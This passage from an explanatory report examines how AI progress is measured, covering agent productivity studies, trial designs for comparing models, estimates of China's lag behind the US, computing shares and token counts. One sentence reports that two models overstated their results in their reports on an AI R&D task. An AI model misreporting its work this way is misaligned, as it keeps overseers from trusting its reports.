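Developers had also started to run several agents at once, so the time per task no longer measured how much work they did. Suppose a developer needs two hours for each of three tasks without AI, or six hours in total. With three agents, the developer starts all three tasks together and finishes them three hours later. Each task appears to take 50% longer, even though the developer gets twice as much work done per hour.

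The trial was a strong test of whether AI helped these developers, but it provides almost no evidence about rankings because it compared working with AI to working without it. Most field studies have the same limitation, since they compare using one product with using none. METR has also explored estimating time savings from coding agents' logs, which would be cheaper and could cover several models. But developers choose which model to use for each job, so a model they use for harder jobs would look worse than it is.

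### Agents at work inside companies

Companies can also count how often agents finish the work that staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks involving writing the code that serves models to users.

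The odds of success rose by a factor of about 2.8 between March and October, while the odds for monitoring were 11 times those for writing serving code. The kind of task mattered more than seven months of progress, so a manager who wants agents to write serving code would learn little from the average.

Researchers at OpenAI choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably pick ones they expect an agent to manage. The 46% may therefore be too high for research tasks in general. If researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, the rise from 23% understates the improvement. The figures compare OpenAI's agents only with its own earlier ones, on a changing mix of tasks.

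This kind of measurement is quick and needs no special tasks, but the agents can be expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and that the heaviest use reached $23,000 a day.

Most companies in the largest available study of deployed agents did not rely on benchmarks. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in regular or trial use. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions and compares the results. The other five built their own test sets, four of them from existing material such as support tickets.

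Teams skipped benchmarks mainly because useful ones were hard to make. One team needed months to collect and label data, and another gave each client different tools and dialogue, so no single test would suit them all. Some mistakes also take time to notice. For example, an AI agent's mistake in insurance work may be found only when a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money.

The interviews partly support the complaint that rankings measure the wrong thing. Teams chose models by testing the strongest ones available to them in their own applications. One team kept old models running because its agent's instructions and tests were fitted to the old model's behavior, and newer models broke the agent. Switching to a model with a higher public ranking would therefore have made the agent work worse, at least until someone rebuilt the software around the new model.

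The theory of compounding errors applies less to most of the deployed systems in the survey, because in 68% of them the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Small differences in step accuracy have little room to grow over so few steps. However, Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, and agents can now work for much longer. The teams came largely from the researchers' own networks, and most of those interviewed were in the Americas.

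### Open-ended research

Two projects have tested whether agents can do research, which has less clear goals than most office work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to improve a training method and compared their best result with a recent human invention that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

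Fable 5 scored one point higher than the other model on the overall index, and the two were almost level on GDPval-AA. Their difference on the research task is weak evidence about which model is the better researcher, because the task was a single problem, where one good idea can decide the result. The difference could still mean that the index misses an important ability.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents handled all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions then reviewed the results and rejected both. An automatic check that the code ran would not have detected the problem.

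Each unpublished question works as a test only for a while. Two newer models in Epoch AI's test had already learned the human method. They did better than the other models but didn't fully match it, and much of their advantage may have come from having learned it. An evaluator needs a supply of new discoveries and experts to judge them, so testing enough models for a ranking is expensive.

### A trial that would compare models

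A direct test of rankings would assign competing models at random to the same stream of live work. Suppose staff at a software company choose which incoming bug reports to give an agent, without knowing which model will get each one. A computer then randomly assigns each report to model A or model B. Maintainers review the code without knowing which model wrote it. The company records whether they merge the code, how much staff time the work takes, what the model costs and whether anyone has to undo the change within a month.

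The company has to count every report it assigns, including those where the agent gives up or an engineer takes over. Otherwise a model that abandons hard jobs would look better than one that attempts them. It should also randomize within each type of task. In OpenAI's figures, success rates ranged from 25% to 79% across task types, so a model that happened to get more of the easy type could win for that reason alone.

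Both models need the same spending limit. The company can use a common harness to compare the models, or each developer's own harness to compare the products. A trial could include both arrangements, but it would need more tasks.

The number of tasks is the main obstacle. If model A succeeds on 46% of tasks, an 80% chance of detecting model B's lead at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly these numbers:

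| Model B's success rate | Tasks for each model |
|---|---|
| 66% | 93 |
| 56% | 390 |
| 51% | 1,560 |

METR's 2025 trial had 246 tasks. At 100 tasks a week, a company would need about seven months to detect the five-point difference in the last row. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so both models in the company's trial might be out of date before it ended.

Giving every bug report to both models, each with its own copy of the project, would save time because the trial would need fewer reports. Only reports where one model succeeds and the other fails show a difference between them. If that happens on 20% of reports, about 625 reports are enough to detect a five-point difference, compared with 3,120 when each report goes to only one model. But maintainers have to review two fixes for each report and can use only one, so nobody learns how the other would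 have performed in use. A company also can't repeat an agent's week of work with colleagues to test a second model.

People may need time to learn how a model behaves, which they can't do if the model changes with every task. Assigning whole teams to one model for a month would give them that time, and would also show how well the model works with a team. The precision of the results would then depend mainly on the number of teams, and few companies have enough of them.

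A trial of two models can only help someone choose between them. Testing a ranking requires a trial of many models that compares their order at work with their order on benchmarks. With eight models, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the rank correlation exceeds about 0.74. The most informative models to include are those that score equally on static tests but very differently on agentic tests, as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in July. If these two performed about equally at work, the agentic tests would be exaggerating the difference between them.

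## National gap estimates: how percentages and months are calculated

Estimates from 2026 of how far China trails the United States in AI include 2.7% and eight months. They are hard to compare because the analysts used different tests, models, dates and units.

The best-known figure, 2.7%, comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, calculates its own percentages, apparently from scores on LiveBench, a benchmark whose organisers regularly replace questions to limit contamination. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports the firm's figures as 9% in May and 6% in June, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the gap fell to about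 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

Other analysts measure the gap as a capability lag in months. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a low of four and a high of 14.

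| Date | Test | Chinese model | American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best on each day | Best on each day | 7 months on average |
| March 2026 | Arena | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | LiveBench | Not named | Not named | 9% |
| May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two of them withheld | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| June 2026 | LiveBench | Probably GLM-5.2 | Not named | 6% |
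| July 2026 | Nine benchmarks, one of them withheld | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| September 2026 | LiveBench | Probably DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not named | About 3% |

### Open-weight lags are not national lags

Several widely quoted figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Epoch AI (2026) found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, about three months behind the best public closed models on Artificial Analysis scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October.

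Estimates of the open-weight lag can resemble the national gap because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But the two gaps can change independently. If OpenAI published the parameters of its best model, the open-weight lag would disappear without any progress by Chinese developers. The lag would grow if Moonshot kept its next model closed, even though China was no further behind.

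In the AI Index, the gap between open-weight and closed models differs from the gap between Chinese and American models. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 49 points, while the best Chinese model, a closed model from ByteDance, trailed it by 39. Some open-weight models are American, and Raschka put the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

The open-weight lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI re-estimated all the scores many times from random samples of its benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these re-estimates. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the lag grew from four months to six.

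### What 2.7% of a rating means

On the Arena website, people enter a request, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into Elo-style ratings like those of GDPval-AA. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the ByteDance model's rating.

Expressing the 39-point gap as a percentage is meaningless because Arena ratings have no natural zero. Arena's formula for predicting votes uses only the difference between two ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction. The gap would still be 39 points, but the percentage would fall from 2.7% (39/1,464) to 1.6% (39/2,464). Subtracting 1,000 points from every rating would raise it to 8.4% (39/464). Stanford HAI also uses inconsistent divisors, giving the 49-point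 gap between closed and open-weight models as 3.4% (49/1,454) in one part of its report and 3.3% (49/1,503) in another.

Under the Elo formula, the 39-point gap means the American model should win about 56% of votes, so the AI Index is right that the two models were close on this test. But Arena voters mostly judge short conversations, so their votes can't show which model would finish a long job. When both responses are good, the vote may come down to taste. The AI Index also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their Arena ratings by adapting models to the platform.

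Some press reports compared the 2.7% with a figure in a different unit. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) describes a fall to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in benchmark scores, while the 2.7% is based on Arena ratings. Fortune (2026) gives Arena ratings for both dates. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, so voters would have preferred GPT-4 about 85% of the time or more. The later figure is 56%, so the gap did shrink substantially.

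Most of that change happened before 2025. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1 on Arena, which corresponds to winning 49% of votes against it. The American lead then fluctuated, and by March 2026 it was 39 points. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the gap had largely closed. That is fair compared with 2023, but the Arena gap was wider than a year earlier.

### Percentages of a test score

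Unlike Arena scores, LiveBench scores have a zero, since a model can get every question wrong. This makes a percentage gap more meaningful, but the gap still depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose the leader scores 80% and the follower 75%, which puts the follower about 6% behind. Their odds of success are 4 to 1 and 3 to 1. If easier questions quadruple both models' odds, they score 94.1% and 92.3%, and the follower is only 2% behind. The gap has shrunk by about two thirds, although the leader's odds are still a third higher than the follower's.

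The fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's figure from 9% to 3% could partly reflect this effect. Adding harder questions would counteract it, but then the May and September figures would come from different tests. Neither press report gives the formula, so readers can't tell whether the percentage is a difference in points or a share of the leader's score. The drop from 9% to 6% took only a month and followed a strong Chinese release, so some of it probably reflects a real narrowing of the gap.

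### Looking backward and looking forward

A lag in months usually looks backward. It is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts this with a forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. If both improve steadily, the two lags are

backward lag = gap in capability / leader's speed

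forward lag = gap in capability / follower's speed.

The backward lag depends on how fast the leader improves. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its index between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI's models gain 14.3 points a year and Anthropic's gain 25. An 8-point gap is a lag of 6.7 months if the leader improves at OpenAI's pace and 3.8 months if it improves at Anthropic's. The lag can therefore shrink because the leader has sped up, even if the follower is no closer in capability.

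The backward lag also does not reflect the leader's latest progress. If Anthropic had released a far stronger model the day after Kimi K3 came out, Kimi K3's backward lag would have stayed the same, because American models would still have passed its level on the same date. Only the capability gap and the forward lag would have grown.

The backward lag grows by a day every day between Chinese releases. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and by Epoch AI's measure no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, when the lag had reached 14 months. If a Chinese model is four months behind at release and no better Chinese model follows for three months, the lag rises from four months to seven and averages 5.5. CAISI's figures are for new models, so they would tend to be lower than Epoch AI's daily average even if both used the same test.

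scaling01 calculated a preliminary Epoch score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which was released on 16 July 2026. That score falls between those of GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, which gives a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. This range reflects only which of the two models is used for comparison, and leaves out the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score, which had a 90% interval of about 154 to 158. On Epoch AI's May scores, American models had reached 154 in December and 158 in April, so the lag could have been anywhere from under three months to about seven.

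scaling01's forward estimate asks when Moonshot will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April with restricted access. Anthropic had published no Epoch score for it, so scaling01 estimated one of 161. Moonshot's trend line reaches that level on 23 December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch. From the day Kimi K3 came out, the remaining wait would be just over five months. Both numbers answer the question of how far behind Moonshot was, so a forward lag needs a stated starting date.

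### The same models on different tests

The choice of test can change the lag more than any of these definitions can. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matched open-weight models with the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. The table compares those lags, and scaling01's for Kimi K3, with lags on other tests, all in months.

| Chinese model | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch Capabilities Index | US government tests |
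|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 | – | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | – | About 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 to 5.3 | – |

China does not do worse on every test that involves agents, so this needs another explanation. According to scaling01, the Artificial Analysis index shows the smallest lags, although agent work and short coding problems made up 58% of it. Kimi K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a mathematics test in Epoch's index, where it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Public agentic tests are also easy to train for, which scaling01 suggests is one reason for China's fast progress on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind are open models?* reports longer lags on private tests, which suggests that whether a test is private may matter as much as its format.

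The two indexes support opposite forecasts. When scaling01 extended the trend lines, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never did on Epoch's. Neither forecast deserves much confidence, because both assume that trends from a few years of releases will continue.

### Kimi K3 and two opposite headlines

Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* within days of Kimi K3's release. The article relied mainly on Arena, where Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). In Arena's text ranking, Kimi K3 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model until June, and cost 40% less.

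A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 was well below the leading models at developing attacks and breaking into a simulated network. The Decoder reported in its headline that the model trailed American models by a wide margin. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* placed it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks.

These findings are compatible because a model can be excellent at one task and mediocre at another. Arena voters chose between web pages, while the government testers measured how far an agent got in a multi-step cyberattack. The Axios headline was a claim about a whole country based on a lead in one kind of work. It would be the same mistake to claim national inferiority from cybersecurity results alone.

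Moonshot's own results are inconclusive. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Nineteen wins is about what chance would produce if Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally capable. scaling01 points out that 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agent work, and none tested cybersecurity or very long inputs. Counting wins also gives a small lead the same weight as a large one.

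Axios made a stronger argument about price. A company may prefer a model that is nearly as good, costs less and can run on its own computers, even if American models are still ahead. Axios also warned that OpenAI and Anthropic were working on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Both had come out by the end of September, so a comparison with July's best American models was soon out of date.

### What the best public model leaves out

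Most national estimates compare the best models that each country's developers have released. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may understate the lead of closed models, because companies sometimes withhold their strongest ones for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its restricted launch. Counting from that date would add six weeks to any lag behind Mythos Preview.

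In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, including the restricted model Mythos Preview changes the American lead much more in some fields than in others. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%, so including Mythos Preview widens the lead from 19 points to 36. On PortBench, the private programming test, including it adds only two points to a lead of 36. On the hacking challenges it adds nothing, since GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview.

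Chinese developers may also have unreleased models. But scaling01 argues that American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, so comparing released models could understate the American lead by about another month.

A comparison of two models also does not measure how many companies in each country could have built one. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong one in June. China would keep its position if any one developer failed, and different companies might overtake American rivals in different fields, such as video generation. In 2025, CAISI had noted the growing number of strong Chinese developers. However, the AI Index counted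 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones that year, so the United States also has many capable developers behind its leading three.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes it harder to predict how a lag will change. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of using millions of exchanges with American models for distillation. A developer that depends heavily on distillation may stay a few months behind indefinitely, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. It could also fall further behind if American companies restricted access to their models. A developer that relies on its own research could overtake the leader.

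Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has contributed. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, but gave several possible reasons besides distillation, including that following a known path is easier than finding a new one. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good at building models and has worked on them since 2021.

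### Short tasks and long ones

Chinese analysts, like American ones, disagree about the size of the gap. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had gone from two or three years behind to two or three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, considered Chinese models broadly equal in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. In April, the American analyst Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese models were several months or more behind.

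Huxiu's *别再问追没追上* (roughly "Stop asking whether they've caught up", June 2026) rejects the idea of a single gap. The essay, by Wang Lingyi, relies mainly on download figures, bug reports and user comments, and treats benchmarks as secondary evidence. Wang concluded that the best Chinese models were close to American ones on short tasks and ahead in some areas, such as small models that people run on their own computers. Wang found them less stable on jobs that lasted hours and involved many files and tools, where they lost information, repeated themselves or made faulty tool calls. Wang expected Chinese coding agents to need another one to two years to catch up on long, complex work.

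Some of the failures the essay describes may be due to the software as much as the model. One user ran a small Qwen model on a Mac with a context of 32,000 tokens. When the harness shortened the record to make it fit, the model forgot which directory it was working in. With 128,000 tokens, it completed the same job in one attempt. In another case, a program that runs open-weight models cut the number 50306 in a tool call to 503. A company with good engineers could fix such problems without waiting for a better model.

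The essay's evidence is weaker than that of a controlled test. People who complain online are not a random sample, and users can misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's trial showed. Several examples compare a small model on a home computer with a large American one, which is not a fair comparison between countries. Wang also had little access to feedback from Chinese companies that use these models internally. However, an American analysis, Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them*, also finds that the United States has a large lead in coding agents that does not seem to be shrinking.

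Other evidence suggests that Chinese models are not generally weak at agent work. Kimi K3.1 Pro was in the three-way tie for first on GDPval-AA, although that test uses publicly available office tasks rather than the long coding jobs Wang had in mind. The gap probably depends on how long the tasks are and how directly developers can train for them.

### When a change in the gap is real

A series of gap figures is good evidence of a trend when the same evaluator runs the same test in the same way each time. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months in May and six in July, but it used different sets of tests. The May set included ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind GPT-5.5, and the July set did not. Dropping one of the tests on which Chinese models did worst could shorten the lag without any improvement in the models. On PortBench, which was in both sets, the newer GLM-5.2 scored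 42%, slightly below V4 Pro's 44%.

Tests by the British government's AISI offer somewhat better evidence that the gap is narrowing in cybersecurity. AISI (2026) measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months in its earlier evaluations, which The Decoder dates to early 2025. This trend covers only open-weight models on one institute's hacking tests. It would be evidence about China as a whole only if closed Chinese models did no better, and it can't show whether the gap is narrowing in other kinds of work.

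## Usage and computing records: how much agent work a country can run

The lag between two countries' best models doesn't show how many copies each country can run. A country with enough chips to run a hundred thousand copies of an agent may get more done than one that can run only a thousand copies of a slightly better agent. Records of chips, usage and spending give some idea of this capacity, but some suggest that the United States has more of it and others that China does.

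### Heim's "virtual employees"

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, argued for counting chips. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought this would matter less than most people believed. American companies spend only a fraction of their computing power on training their leading models, so a country with far fewer chips can still set aside enough for a few such projects. Heim compared chips to factory equipment. A country with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost and can try fewer new designs.

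Heim asked readers to think of AI systems as "virtual employees", like remote colleagues they have never met. The number an economy can employ depends on its computing power. In Heim's chart, the United States has 77% of total computing power and China has 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to one, although he writes that the American advantage is roughly ten to one.

The ratio for running agents could be higher than 6.4, because the totals also include research and training. If keeping up with the best models takes 5% of the world's computing power in either country, the United States would have 72% of the world total left and China 7%, a ratio of about ten to one.

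### Estimates of each country's computing power

The latest estimate, published in October 2026, is close to Heim's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI derived these shares from customs records.

Other estimates differ mainly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both. It estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, out of about 20 million worldwide. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. An older Epoch AI estimate covers known clusters of chips by location.

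| Estimate | Chips covered | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | All AI computing power | 77% | 12% |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Known clusters, by location | About 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Leading chips, by owner | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China and chips rented abroad | No estimate | About 14% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips since 2022, by destination | 72% | About 10% |

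The American advantage therefore ranges from about fivefold to fourteenfold. ChinaTalk's figure for China is higher than the ownership estimate mostly because it adds about 1 million H100-equivalents rented abroad and 450,000 smuggled ones. Both additions are very uncertain, and ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn that the data on Chinese clusters cover only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds.

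The unit itself may understate China's capacity to run agents. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but the speed at which a chip runs a model also depends on how fast it can move data in and out of memory. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, with slow arithmetic and fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million of them, which ChinaTalk counts as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although it considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. (Other chips would need the same adjustment, so China's share would not rise by as much.)

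China's capacity is also growing quickly. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), a Korean-language report from China's state news agency, gives an official figure of 2,185 exaflops for June 2026, up 177% in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The total equals about 2.2 million H100s if the figure is for operations on 16-bit numbers, or 1.1 million if it is for 8-bit numbers. Despite this growth, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies' share of the world's chips had fallen over time. It estimates that Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year.

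### From chips to completed tasks

The number of tasks that a country's agents can complete in a day is

*N* = *C* × *p* / *k*,

where *C* is the computing power available for running agents that day, *k* is the amount that one attempt uses, and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose country A has six times as much computing power as country B, and A's agents succeed on 60% of tasks and B's on 50%. If each attempt uses the same computing power in both countries, A completes 6 × 0.6/0.5 = 7.2 times as many tasks. If B's model needs only a third as much per attempt, the ratio falls to 2.4.

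A benchmark score is at best an estimate of *p*, and it does not measure capacity or efficiency, which both matter more in this example. The ten-point difference in scores multiplies A's output relative to B's by only 1.2, while A's additional chips multiply it by six and B's greater efficiency divides it by three.

Success rates can matter much more on long tasks. In the government testers' simulated network attack, the best model finished seven attempts in ten and Kimi K3 finished one in ten. At those rates, A would complete 14 times as many tasks as B, even after allowing for B's efficiency. If B's model can't do a task at all, extra chips won't help. On routine work that both models nearly always complete, *p* is almost the same for both countries, so only chips and efficiency matter.

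A threefold difference in efficiency is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can measure it well. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though the two had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index in January. Moonshot's models of that generation have a trillion parameters but use only 32 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers store parameters as 4-bit or 8-bit numbers to save memory, and have found more efficient ways for a model to process long inputs.

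Prices are a poor measure of computing power because they also reflect profits and subsidies. DeepSeek's low prices don't seem to come from selling at a loss. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that the company's gross margin on selling access to its models was 82.9%, so serving them cost about 17% of what customers paid. But American developers may have even higher margins, and cheap tokens save nothing if a model uses four times as many per task.

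*C* is uncertain too. According to Epoch AI, the top AI developers do not use much of the world's AI computing power. Chips in American data centers also run agents for customers in other countries. A country's share of computing power is therefore only a rough guide to how much agent work it can do for itself.

### Shortages in China and the United States

Shortages are more direct evidence of a limit on supply. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (April 2026) reported that major Chinese developers and cloud companies were slowing down services, restricting access and raising prices because demand exceeded the supply of chips. According to the AI-generated digest on Caixin's page, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had limited sales of its coding plan to 20% of their previous level, and Alibaba Cloud had stopped selling its basic coding package.

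Kimi K3 scored high on benchmarks, but in July, days after its release, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reports that requests over 48 hours came close to the limit of the company's clusters, so it stopped accepting new retail subscribers and kept its chips for existing ones.

American developers limited use as well. In April, Anthropic stopped letting Claude Code subscribers use their ordinary plan with outside tools such as OpenClaw, a free harness for personal agents. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* says that Anthropic charged extra for such use and cited engineering constraints. The digest on Caixin's page attributes the change to inefficient agents that used so many tokens that the subscriptions lost money. This restriction was milder than closing sales, since customers could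 continue by paying more.

The Chinese shortage looks more severe because it affected many companies at once, and some of them turned customers away. That fits Heim's argument, and so does the difference in resources between companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

But a shortage shows only that demand exceeded supply at the price charged. Any company with a sudden success can run out of chips, and a developer that sells tokens at a quarter of a rival's price will run out sooner. Official figures put average use of Chinese computing facilities at 71.4% in June, so some capacity was idle between the two episodes. The idle chips may have been too slow, in the wrong place or held by companies that did not run popular models.

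### The case for adoption

Many analysts think that the number of people and businesses using AI matters more than having the best model. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Stimson Center) that models close to the frontier can bring large productivity gains in manufacturing, logistics and health care if companies build them into everyday work. People are slower to use a technology they distrust, however good it is. Klaassen and McDonald cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

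Brookings describes China's AI industry as competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. Free models help with adoption because companies anywhere can download and adapt them. Luong adds that wide use in factories produces data that American developers can't easily get and that Chinese companies can use to improve their models. If so, a country that starts with slightly worse models could end up with better ones for industrial work.

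The CFR article has the best evidence about agents specifically. In mid-March, China had about 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw and the United States had 48,900. Tencent let people control agents through WeChat, which many Chinese people already used for messages and payments, and some city governments offered free computing credits. American users had to connect their agents to each service themselves.

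This case has weak points. Much of Klaassen and McDonald's evidence concerns industrial robots and automated ports. It shows that China is good at deploying machinery but is weak evidence about agents that run on language models. China also has about four times as many people as the United States, so OpenClaw was more common per person there than in China. Copies of OpenClaw in China may also be running American models.

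Heim, like these analysts, wrote that leadership might depend on deploying AI at scale rather than on the quality of individual models, but they disagree about what holds deployment back. A country's agents complete only as much work as its chips can run or its people request, whichever is less. If country A could complete 7.2 million tasks a day and country B 1 million, but people in each country requested only 1 million, both would complete the same number and A's extra chips would sit idle. The shortages of April and July suggest that chips were the limit for several Chinese companies then, but they don't show that American businesses were using all the capacity available to them.

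### China's token counts

The number of tokens China's models process each day is the most striking evidence of AI adoption there. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports a rise from about 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that the total had passed 500 trillion by June.

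Other statements from Chinese officials and state media are hard to reconcile with 500 trillion. *China's AI sector sees "explosive growth"* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang said daily use of Chinese models had passed 100 trillion by the end of May. In August, Xinhua was still reporting more than 140 trillion. These statements could all be literally true, since a total above 500 trillion is also above 100 trillion, but it would be odd for a premier praising the industry to choose such a low number. The counts may differ in what they include, such as companies' own apps or Chinese models running abroad.

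The higher figure could be right. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao model alone passed 180 trillion tokens a day in June, more than the whole country's March total.

An agent's token count depends heavily on whether it includes reread input. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens and processes 10 million tokens of input, of which 500,000 are new and the rest are reread, the full count is 10.2 million. Without the reread input, the count is 700,000, about a fifteenth as many.

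Token counts also don't measure how many tasks agents complete. An executive at a Chinese computing company told The Business Times that a single exchange with a reasoning model used to take about 10,000 tokens and now takes more than 50,000. With that change, token usage would rise fivefold even if people asked no more questions. Tokens spent on failed attempts count the same as tokens spent on successful ones, and an agent that searches a project for hours adds more to the total than one that fixes the fault immediately. A total of 500 trillion tokens a day would amount to 10 billion exchanges at 50,000 tokens each, or 500 million attempts at agent tasks at a million tokens each, whether or not the attempts succeeded.

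There is no American total to compare with China's. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that customers of Google's programming interface used nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, or about 46 trillion a day. That figure covers one sales channel of one company, so comparing it with a Chinese national total would greatly understate American use.

### OpenRouter's rankings

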